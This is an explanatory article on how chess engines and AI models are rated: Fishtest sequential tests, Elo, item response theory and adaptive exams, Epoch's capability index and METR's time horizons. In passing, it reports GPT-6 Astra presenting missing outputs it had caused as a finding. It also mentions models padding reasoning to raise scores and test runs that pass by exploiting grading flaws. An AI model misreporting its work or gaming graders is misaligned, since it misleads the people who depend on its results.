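Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes two tests that a proposed change normally has to pass. In the first, each side has 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move, and the hypotheses are gains of 0 and 2 normalized points. In the second, each side has 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, and the hypotheses are gains of 0.5 and 2.5 points. Both tests use 5% error rates. Stockfish's records give the stopping bounds as ±2.94, which is the 4.25 bits above expressed in natural logarithms.

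The first test should take about 160,000 games on average to settle a change worth exactly 0 or exactly 2 normalized points, and about 260,000 for a change worth 1 point. Larger gains take far fewer games. In December 2025, a change to how the engine shares information between processors scored about 6 ordinary Elo points better and passed a short test in 14,992 games, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251228-1359* (2025). On the same site, *Dev Builds » 20260218-0458* (2026) lists a small speed-up that scored less than one point better and took 262,880 games, and *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) lists a more ordinary change that took 89,472 short games and 95,880 longer ones.

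Developers use different bounds to test changes that simplify the code. The simpler version doesn't have to be stronger, so the two hypotheses are a loss of 1.75 normalized points and a gain of 0.25. One change in August 2026 passed with these bounds after 41,504 short games and 111,234 longer ones, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629* (2026) reports.

A worthless change has a 5% chance of passing the first test, and less than one chance in 400 of passing both if the results are independent. But if someone tries five worthless versions of an idea, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes the first test. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* therefore suggests a limit of four or five tries.

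According to the same page, the measured gains of successful changes are too high on average, since a change is more likely to pass when luck has raised its score. When the developers later run a long match against an old release, the total gain is usually smaller than the sum of the separate estimates. The sequential test controls how often the project accepts a bad change, but the final score in that test is a biased estimate of how good the change is.

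### Ranking players stronger than the referee

The referee in all these matches is a program that checks whether moves are legal, whether a game is over and whether a player has run out of time. Because the rules alone determine the winner, the referee can rank players far stronger than any human without being able to play chess itself. Small gains also add up over many changes. In the Stockfish project's tests, version 19, released in 2026, was up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18 and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost.

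Ratings can also compare engines that have never played each other. If A has ten-to-one odds against B, and B has ten-to-one odds against C, the Elo formula gives A hundred-to-one odds against C. The volunteer-run Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) use this method. A December 2025 list for Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions, rated 558 programs from 800,876 games (CCRL, 2025). Torch was first with 4090 and Stockfish 17.1 was second with 4081, each with a margin of error of 10 points, so it was still unclear which was better, even after thousands of games.

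These ratings are relative, because the formula uses only the differences between them. Adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change the formula's predictions. CCRL (2026) gave Stockfish 18 a rating of 4103 two months later, while the highest FIDE rating any human had reached by 2025 was Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The gap between these numbers doesn't measure how much stronger Stockfish is, because the two lists rate separate groups of players. A rating also doesn't show how close an engine comes to perfect play.

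Which version is stronger can also depend on the conditions. In November 2025 a set of adjustments to Stockfish failed its test with short thinking times after 108,320 games, then passed the one with longer times after 43,272, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251122-0656* (2025). The adjustments in the May 2026 test passed twice with very long thinking times but measured 1.5 points worse, plus or minus 1.5, in short games. A Stockfish maintainer, quoted in *Question, how do you define balanced opening, unbalanced opening, advantageous opening*, also reported a case in which the measured gain differed considerably between a balanced collection of openings and an unbalanced one. Changes that pass Fishtest are somewhat more likely to suit the openings it uses.

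A player that beats one opponent may not beat another, either. Suppose A beats B in 76% of games, B beats C in 76%, and C beats A in 76%. The Elo system would give all three the same rating and wrongly predict 50% for every match. In Go, researchers trained a program to exploit KataGo, an engine stronger than any human. The program won most of its games against KataGo, yet human amateurs could beat it. A match between the two programs, however long, would have ranked the weaker player higher. Results against many different opponents would have revealed the mistake.

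## Adaptive exams for language models

An exam question tells us most about a candidate's ability when its difficulty roughly matches that ability. Adaptive exams such as the GMAT, which business schools use for admissions, therefore choose questions based on the candidate's answers so far. Evaluators have begun to test language models this way because running a model through thousands of questions is slow and expensive. One study used about 41 questions in place of 5,600. The method relies on item response theory, so a short test's accuracy depends on how well that theory's assumptions hold.

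### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The success curve from the first section is the simplest version of item response theory, known as the one-parameter or Rasch model after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It is equally steep for every question. In practice, some questions separate strong takers from weak ones much more sharply than others, so the two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a. If θ is a test taker's ability and b is a question's difficulty, the chance of a right answer is

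p = 1/(1 + e^−a(θ − b))

When a is 1, a test taker one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance of success and a taker one unit below has a 27% chance. When a is 2, the chances are 88% and 12%. When a is 0, ability makes no difference, so the question can't measure it. When a is negative, weaker takers do better than stronger ones, usually because something is wrong with the question.

Multiple-choice questions need one more adjustment, since a taker who knows nothing can still guess. The three-parameter model adds a floor, c, below which the chance of success never falls:

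p = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^−a(θ − b))

With four options, c is often around 0.25.

### Calibration

Evaluators first have to estimate these numbers for every question, a step called calibration. They start from a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each taker and a column for each question. For any guess at the abilities, difficulties and discriminations, the curve gives the probability of each answer in the table. If answers are independent once we know the taker's ability, multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole table. A computer then adjusts the guesses to make that probability as high as possible. To do this, Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, improve the ability estimates while holding the question estimates fixed, then do the reverse, and repeat.

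As with chess ratings, the table can't determine where the scale starts. It also can't determine how large the units are, so analysts usually set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 1.2 then means 1.2 standard deviations above the average model in the calibration group, and the same model would have a different number in a different group.

Once the questions are calibrated, a new test taker's ability is the only unknown. In the Rasch model, the most probable ability is the one at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. Suppose a test taker answers ten questions of difficulty 0 and ten of difficulty 2, and gets 12 right in total. At an ability of 1.5, the expected number of right answers is 8.2 in the first group and 3.8 in the second, which adds up to 12, so the estimate is 1.5.

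In the two-parameter model, it matters which questions a taker gets right, because each right answer counts in proportion to the question's discrimination. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, give an example from WinoGrande, a test of common sense in which models work out what a pronoun refers to. Two models each scored 83.3%, but one had an estimated ability of 1.2 and the other 0.6. The model with the higher estimate did better on the harder questions, which were also the more discriminating ones.

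### How much one answer reveals

To choose good questions, we need to know how much an answer is likely to tell us about ability. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The logarithm of the probability of the answer is

y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

In the two-parameter model, p rises with ability at a rate of a·p(1 − p). Using this, the slope of the log-probability as ability changes simplifies to

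a(y − p)

A steep slope means that the answer fits abilities on one side much better than abilities on the other. The slope is a(1 − p) after a right answer, which has probability p, and −ap after a wrong one, which has probability 1 − p. These average out to zero, so statisticians take the average of the squared slope instead:

p·a²(1 − p)² + (1 − p)·a²p² = a²p(1 − p)

This quantity, called the Fisher information, adds up across independent questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total.

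Fisher information is related to the bits in the earlier sections. If two abilities differ by a small distance d, a question provides on average about 0.72 × its Fisher information × d² bits of evidence for telling them apart. A lead of 100 Elo points is 0.58 units on this scale. Against an equal opponent, the formula gives 0.060 bits per game, close to the 0.057 calculated for chess.

Suppose a is 1 and every question matches the taker's ability, so that p is 50%. Each question then has an information of 0.25, and the standard error after n questions is 2/√n, which is 0.5 for 16 questions and 0.2 for 100. If the taker's estimated ability is 0, its true success rate on questions of average difficulty could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73% after 16 questions, and from 40% to 60% after 100.

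If the questions are three units too easy, the taker gets 95% of them right and each question's information is only 0.045. The evaluator then needs about 5.5 times as many questions for the same precision, or roughly 89 instead of 16 and 553 instead of 100. Guessing also increases the number of questions needed. With a guessing floor of 0.25, a question whose difficulty equals the taker's ability has an information of 0.15, so 27 questions give the same precision as 16 without guessing.

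Doubling a question's discrimination quadruples the information it provides when its difficulty matches the model's ability, but narrows the range of abilities over which it is useful. When difficulty and ability are three units apart, a question with a discrimination of 2 provides about a fifth as much information as one with a discrimination of 1.

### The adaptive loop

An adaptive test repeats four steps:

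1. Estimate the taker's ability from the answers so far. Before the first answer, use the average of the calibration group.
2. Find the unused question with the most information at that ability, and ask it.
3. Update the estimate and its standard error.
4. Stop if the standard error is small enough or the test has reached its maximum length. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Suppose our initial estimate of a test taker's ability is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and we have questions of every difficulty, all with a discrimination of 1. The first question has difficulty 0. A right answer raises the mean of the updated curve to 0.41, which becomes the difficulty of the next question. Another right answer raises the mean to 0.76, and a wrong answer to the third question lowers it to 0.46, with the steps shrinking as evidence accumulates.

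The stopping rule resembles the one for sequential chess matches, except that the test stops when the estimate is precise enough instead of when one of two hypotheses is accepted.

### From fixed subsets to ATLAS

The first attempts to shorten AI benchmarks with item response theory gave every model the same reduced set of questions. Maia Polo and colleagues' tinyBenchmarks (2024) used about 100 questions per benchmark, and Kipnis and colleagues' metabench (2025) selected informative questions using results from more than 5,000 models. A fixed set has to cover the whole range of ability, so many of its questions are too easy or too hard for any one model.

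Hofmann and colleagues' Fluid Benchmarking (2025) chooses questions adaptively. According to Li and colleagues, it was calibrated on 102 language models and gives each model a fixed number of questions. Its main use is to track a model's progress during pretraining, the long first stage of training. Hofmann and colleagues found that choosing the most informative questions greatly reduced how often models received faulty ones. Faulty questions tend to distinguish poorly between stronger and weaker models, so they are rarely the most informative.

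Li and colleagues' own system, ATLAS, tests finished models and stops when it reaches a chosen precision. They calibrated it with the three-parameter curve, using public leaderboard answers from 3,467 to 4,680 models per benchmark. ATLAS picks each question at random from the five most informative, to avoid overusing the same ones. Each test has 30 to 500 questions.

The table shows results for the 386 to 521 models per benchmark that Li and colleagues left out of the calibration. The target standard error for ATLAS was 0.1. The ability error is the average distance between a model's estimated ability and the estimate based on every question in the bank. The score error is the average distance from the model's actual percentage on the bank. Figures in brackets are for 100 random questions.

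| Benchmark | Questions in bank | Questions used | Ability error | Score error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 1,045 | 70 | 0.155 (0.167) | 4.8 (4.9) |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 627 | 48 | 0.064 (0.103) | 2.3 (2.1) |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 5,600 | 41 | 0.157 (0.240) | 2.0 (2.4) |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1,306 | 70 | 0.150 (0.150) | 3.9 (2.6) |
| ARC (school science) | 839 | 89 | 0.084 (0.183) | 3.2 (2.9) |

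ATLAS estimated ability better than 100 random questions did on four benchmarks and equally well on GSM8K, always with fewer questions. When the goal was to predict the plain percentage score, ATLAS still used fewer questions, but its errors were similar to those from random questions on four benchmarks and clearly larger on GSM8K.

The standard errors also seem too small. If an estimate has a standard error of 0.1 and its errors follow a bell curve, the average error should be about 0.08. On WinoGrande, HellaSwag and GSM8K it was nearly twice that. One plausible cause is that ATLAS tends to pick questions with high estimated discrimination, and some of those estimates are high by chance. Evaluators should therefore check an adaptive test's error bars against full-length results before relying on them.

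### Partial credit and scaling laws

Many tasks are graded on a scale rather than as right or wrong. A translation or summary, for example, usually gets a score between 0 and 1 from a formula that compares it with a reference text or from another language model. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) extend adaptive testing to such scores in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*. They use the same curve for the expected score, μ, and assume that actual scores have variance k·μ(1 − μ) around it. A single number, k, measures how noisy the scoring is and equals 1/a² in the earlier notation. Since the variance has the same form as before, the adaptive loop needs little change.

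Balkır and colleagues also observed that evaluators often want to know only which model is better. Their program stops testing two neighbouring models in the ranking once their order is sufficiently certain. If two models' estimated abilities differ by 0.6 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.2, the probability that the higher-ranked model is better is about 98%, which is enough at the 95% confidence setting they used. The program spends the remaining questions on closer pairs and favours whichever model is cheaper to run. If it runs out of budget, it can report a tie.

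On five benchmarks, this method used 2% of the questions and put about seven in eight pairs of models in the right order. A random selection of the same size ordered about four in five correctly. When the program ranked a pair with high confidence, the order was correct 99% of the time. These figures leave out calibration, which takes more work than the method saves until roughly 70 models have taken the test.

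Takayama and Shimizu use another kind of partial credit, scoring a language model on a multiple-choice question by the probability it assigns to the right option. This score is less noisy than a single right or wrong answer. In their simulations, adding 50 takers with known probabilities to 100 ordinary ones improved the calibration slightly more than adding 100 more ordinary takers.

The two kinds of score aren't interchangeable, though. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models that appeared in two collections of results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. One collection recorded the probability each model gave the right option, and the other recorded only whether its answer was right or wrong. Ability estimates tended to be higher when based on right and wrong answers. This makes sense, because a model that gives the right option a probability of 40% and the other three 20%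 each would score 0.4 in the first collection and full marks in the second. When they counted only each model's top choice, most of the average gap disappeared, but differences remained for particular models and subjects.

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses estimated abilities to predict how models improve as they are trained with more computing power. Across 6,612 saved versions of models, ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power. A developer can therefore test a few versions, extend the line and use the calibrated questions to turn the predicted ability into a predicted score. With 50 questions per benchmark, this method guided decisions about as well as, or better than, the traditional method that uses all the questions.

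Truong and colleagues also report that probabilities from only two test takers can be enough for calibration. That result comes from a simulation in which the probabilities differed from the curve by only about one percentage point. Real models depart from the curve by much more, so two test takers would rarely be enough.

### When the assumptions fail

An adaptive test depends more on its assumptions than an ordinary one, because it uses the curve to infer how a model would do on the questions it skips.

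One assumption is that a single ability explains a model's answers. Suppose model A has ability 2 in maths and 0 in programming, while model B has the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of maths and programming questions, all of difficulty 1, both would score about 50% and get the same overall ability. The curve would then predict 50% for each on maths alone, but A would get 73% and B 27%. If the maths questions had higher discriminations, an adaptive test would choose mostly maths questions and rank A well ahead. For this reason, Li and colleagues recommend balancing the subjects.

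A single ability fits models' answers better in some subjects than in others. Takayama and Shimizu measured how strongly answers to different questions varied together across 6,544 models. One common pattern accounted for 64% of the variation in high school psychology and 21% in high school maths. The maths questions were also poor at separating stronger models from weaker ones, and 121 of the 270 had an estimated discrimination of zero. These results don't prove that maths involves several abilities, because the questions were very hard for most of these models, and even a single shared ability is difficult to detect when many takers are close to guessing.

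Another assumption is that questions keep the same difficulty for new models. A new training method may make some kinds of question much easier and leave others as hard as before. Li and colleagues tested this by calibrating on ARC answers from 2,998 models released before May 2024, then testing 322 later ones. The average error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. The increase was modest, but the later models were still similar enough to fit on the same scale. A different problem arises when a model solves nearly every question in the bank, because no questions are left that match its ability.

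Leaked questions can raise an estimate however long the test is. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of the bank, and its other answers follow the curve with a discrimination of 1. The test raises the difficulty until the model gets half the questions right. The model is then getting all the memorised questions right and 37.5% of the others, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. Its real ability is about half a unit below the estimate, and more questions would only narrow the error bars around the wrong value. Adaptive tests show each model less of the bank (in Li and colleagues' experiments, two models' tests shared 11% to 23% of their questions), but this offers little protection if the whole bank is on the internet.

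Some questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. Strong models lose points for answering them correctly, while weaker ones sometimes pick the marked answer by mistake, so the discrimination of these questions can become negative. The formula for Fisher information squares the discrimination, so a question with a strongly negative value can look very informative. In a statistical model with a single discrimination for all questions, a faulty question pushes the estimate in the wrong direction. Balkır and colleagues remove questions on which better models tend to score lower, and Li and colleagues remove any whose correlation with the total score is below 0.1.

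These filters can also remove good questions. If only the best two of 3,500 models solve a question, and their total scores are 2.5 standard deviations above the average, the correlation between solving that question and total score is only about 0.06. Li and colleagues' filter would delete the question, even though evaluators would need questions like it to test stronger models later.

### A precise copy of a flawed benchmark

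Evaluators usually judge a short test by how closely it reproduces the full benchmark's result. If the full benchmark overstates a model's capability by ten points, a short test that reproduces its result exactly does too. A short test's error in measuring capability combines its deviation from the full benchmark with the full benchmark's own error, and choosing better questions mainly reduces the deviation.

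Balkır and colleagues state openly that they assume the benchmark's scores reflect a capability the user cares about, and that they try only to recover the ranking the full benchmark would give. That is reasonable for a company that already trusts a benchmark and wants to run it more cheaply. But many benchmarks have not been shown to deserve that trust. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI had reached verdicts on four more benchmarks, grading one as verified and three as flawed. Four others did not provide enough information for a verdict.

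Li and colleagues offer some evidence that estimated ability is more than a copy of the score. They ranked models on GSM8K and on MMLU's elementary maths questions. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.74 when based on estimated ability and 0.50 when based on plain scores. For college and high school chemistry, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.44. The ability estimates therefore seem to reflect something that related benchmarks share. They would also reflect shared flaws, such as a multiple-choice format that suits some models better than others.

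### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index extends item response theory from questions to whole benchmarks, using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025). The method treats each benchmark like a single question with partial credit, and a model's score on it follows the two-parameter curve. Models don't all have to take the same tests, because shared benchmarks link them, just as shared opponents link chess engines that have never played each other. When models saturate an old benchmark, harder ones can still separate them.

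Scores on the index can change as new results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Mantell and Stewart give Fable 5.1 a score of 166. A two-point gap between models is therefore no larger than the difference between Fable 5.1's two published scores.

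The ranking also depends on the subject. Lee reports separate indices for maths and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in maths but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. A software company that chose between them on the overall index would have picked the model that scored lower in software engineering.

### The index and real work

In October 2026 Epoch tested whether leading models could do its staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected the models' work or sent it back for revision.

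The models' failures often came from poor judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for other models too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a cluttered chart. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, which is also easier to turn into a benchmark.

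Epoch ran another trial in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index.

These results are consistent with the index, which ranks models but doesn't define a score at which a model is good enough for a job. Epoch's tasks might simply be harder than most benchmarks on the same scale, in which case models should do better on them as their index scores rise. Or the tasks might need abilities that the benchmarks barely measure, so a model could gain many points without getting much better at the work. Six models with similar scores are too few to distinguish these explanations. Testing weaker models on the same tasks would show how closely task success follows the index.

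The trials are limited by their small sample of 11 tasks from one organisation. If a model fails all 11, the Wilson interval for its success rate still reaches 26%, even if we treat the tasks as a random draw from Epoch's work. Hong and colleagues also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. This is reasonable for tracking the work that remains, but the trial therefore understates how much of Epoch's work the models can do.

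### One number or a profile

One alternative to a single index is to measure several abilities separately. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025) rate each question on 18 scales that describe its demands, such as kinds of knowledge and reasoning. They then use a model's results to estimate how high a demand it can meet on each scale. With this profile, they can predict the model's success on a new question from that question's demands. Because the difficulty ratings come from written criteria, they don't depend on which models were in a calibration group. Other evaluators also avoid this dependence by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people.

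A test can also measure a second trait that isn't an ability. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, record how much reasoning a model writes before it answers. Among more than 80 open models, those with greater ability in maths tended to write more, so the length of the reasoning helps to estimate ability when there are few answers. In their comparisons, using length together with right and wrong answers predicted results on unseen questions better than using the answers alone. However, a model that pads its reasoning would get a somewhat higher ability estimate for the same answers.

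Profiles need more data because every ability needs its own matched questions. If one ability takes 100 questions to measure with a standard error of 0.2, 18 unrelated abilities would take 1,800. Closely related abilities need fewer questions, but then a single number also loses less information. The index is probably enough for tracking how fast the best models are improving. Deciding whether to give a model a particular job requires knowing about the abilities that job uses, and the difference between GPT-6 Astra's results in maths and in software engineering is already large enough to change the choice.

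## METR's time horizons: a test short of hard tasks

An adaptive exam rates a model only relative to other models, which doesn't much help a company decide what work to give it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead measures a model's capability by how long tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time.

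*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A year later, METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. The 95% interval for the top model's horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours, although estimates of the growth rate were much steadier.

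### From timed tasks to a horizon

The version of the test that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take people about a second and the longest less than 30 hours, and a program can grade the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure, which has five steps:

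1. Time people on the tasks. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
2. Run the model on every task, typically six to eight times. Staff first adjust its tools and prompts on a separate set of tasks, and afterwards they look for runs that passed by exploiting a flaw in the grading.
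3. Fit a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length.
4. Find the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.
5. Repeat the fit on resampled data to see how much the answer varies.

The curve in step 3 is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the success curve from the earlier sections, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Human times set the difficulties in advance, so METR can fit each model's curve separately, without a calibration group of other models.

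A computer picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Each task has a weight of 1 divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80% the horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β), which can be far shorter. METR's figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6 and an h of about 12 hours, so its 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes.

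The resampling in step 5 is called a hierarchical bootstrap. The computer draws families at random from the suite, so that some appear several times and others not at all. It then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and fits the curve again. After many repeats, the middle 95% of the fitted horizons form the interval. Drawing whole families accounts for similar tasks passing or failing together, which widened Miller's error bars on reading tests. The interval still can't reflect uncertainty about kinds of work that the suite doesn't contain.

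### What half the time means

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The horizon also doesn't apply to all 12-hour work. METR says the human times are closest to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, since people who do the same work every day would be quicker. Horizons also vary by field. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, Kwa (2026) says they were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve using a computer by sight than on software tasks.

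A model's chance of success can be far from even on individual tasks near its horizon. METR examined how OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. The time a task takes people therefore leaves out much of what makes it hard for a model.

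This also limits how much repeated runs can add. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data and counted how often a model's runs on a task all had the same result. If the runs were independent and succeeded with the probabilities given by the curve, they would all agree in about 60% of cases. They actually agreed in 83%. A second run usually gives the same result as the first, so the precision of a horizon depends mainly on the number of different tasks.

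### Error bars near the top of the suite

When METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, its test had 170 tasks, of which 14 were at least eight hours long. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa, who helped design the measure, wrote that the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more to 31. This narrowed the confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon, but Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and the interval for the most capable model was again as wide as before.

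| Model and suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 228 tasks | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 170 tasks | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 228 tasks | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 228 tasks (corrected) | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 h to 66 h | 12 |

The interval widens because the curve is shallow and there is little data at its far end. With a β of 0.6 and a horizon of 12 hours, the formula gives a 56% chance of success on 8-hour tasks and a 37% chance on 30-hour ones. If the true chance on 12-hour tasks were 60% rather than 50%, the horizon would nearly double, to just under 24 hours. That difference of ten percentage points is close to the standard error of nine points for a success rate near 50% measured on 31 independent tasks.

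The shortage of long tasks most affects the upper end of the estimate's range. A model's failures on long tasks are the only evidence against a very long horizon. If a model passed every run, a larger h would always fit better and the estimate would have no upper limit. Some of the resampled data sets contain few of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, and these data sets produce enormous horizons. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that there are fewer very long tasks than medium ones, and more of the long ones have lengths that are guesses. METR had timed people completing only 5 of the 31 longest. Of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time.

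METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval that reached 98 hours, as the newsletter Natural 20 reported. METR then found a mistake in its program. A penalty on steep slopes, a common way to avoid extreme estimates, had made every curve too shallow. Most of the evidence about a strong model comes from tasks shorter than its horizon, and a shallower curve through the same successes falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty in March 2026 cut the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes.

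The choice of tasks mattered even more. About 15% of the suite is public, so a model could in principle have seen those tasks in training. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note for METR, Barry (2026) recalculated the horizons without the public tasks. Most changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in between none and half of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry thinks Opus 4.6 is simply good at optimisation, which these tasks require. That seems plausible, so the higher figure isn't obviously wrong. But a model's measured time horizon should not change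 by almost five hours depending on whether a handful of tasks of one type are included.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current task suite. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so any horizon above that was entirely an extrapolation.

### Short tasks, noisy lengths and curve shapes

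Barry also tested how much the results depended on the analysis. In one experiment, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The changed results were strictly better than the model's real ones, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

The cause is the model's occasional failures on very easy tasks. Suppose a steep curve gives a 99.9% chance of success on a one-minute task and the model fails. That failure had a 1 in 1,000 chance under the curve, so it counts against the curve by 10 bits. It would count against a shallower curve that gave 98% by only 5.6 bits. A few such failures make the best-fitting curve shallower, and it then has to cross 50% at a longer task length to stay close to the other results. Removing the failures let the curve become steep again and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

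Barry tried other curves that are less sensitive to these failures, including one that caps the chance of success at 99.5% and several that assume almost nothing about the curve's shape. For recent models, these curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare the curves, Barry left out each family of tasks in turn and predicted the model's results on it. The most accurate method used the same slope for every model, which suggests that the data are too sparse to estimate a separate slope for each.

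METR's method also treats task lengths as exact. Barry estimated that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. Because of these errors, the tasks listed as longest probably include many whose lengths were overestimated. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

Capping task lengths at eight hours lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%. Barry then added extra noise to the lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizon with no noise. This put Opus 4.6 at 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks alone. The method is very uncertain, and Barry couldn't rule out a correction of zero or of 60%.

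Barry concluded that reasonable changes to the analysis generally leave the estimates inside METR's published intervals, and that the selection of tasks is a bigger source of uncertainty. But most of the alternative analyses lower the estimates, so the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is more likely to be too high than too low, at least for the kinds of task in the suite.

### When longer tasks are no harder

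METR's formula assumes that multiplying a task's length by ten always makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with the results of 26 models on all 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures, as in item response theory, and fitted a curve relating difficulty to the time humans take. The curve can bend anywhere to fit the data, except that longer tasks can never be easier on average.

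Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the time tasks take humans, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. A 25-minute task was on average barely harder for a model than a 3-minute one, so within this range a slight improvement moves a model's 50% horizon a long way. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though the two steps look the same size on METR's chart.

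To check this, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, and their flexible curves did better than a straight line by all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from a few models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the flexible and straight versions are nearly the same, so this work is more useful for interpreting progress around the time of GPT-4 than for judging whether 12 hours is right for Opus 4.6.

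Nguyen and Fithian also found that their estimates of overall ability, once rescaled, matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's method may be measuring general ability at these tasks and expressing it in hours. Hours are a convenient unit, but they are accurate only where harder tasks also take people longer.

### Why METR does not report a 99% horizon

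An employer might care more about tasks a model almost never fails. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%, especially when mistakes are costly and hard to spot.

The 99% horizon the formula gives is close to meaningless, because a few failures on trivial tasks can change it more than tenfold. For Opus 4.6 it is about 20 seconds, but it rises to nearly four minutes if we use the slope from Barry's experiment with the failures on short tasks removed.

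Measuring it properly would require estimating a 1% failure rate directly at each task length, which Kwa thinks would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of lengths. So many are needed because failures are rare. Under the binomial model, a system with a true success rate of 99% would fail about 3 of 300 independent tasks on average, and would have a 5% chance of failing none. With 30 tasks, it would pass them all about three times in four, and its results would then look the same as a perfect system's.

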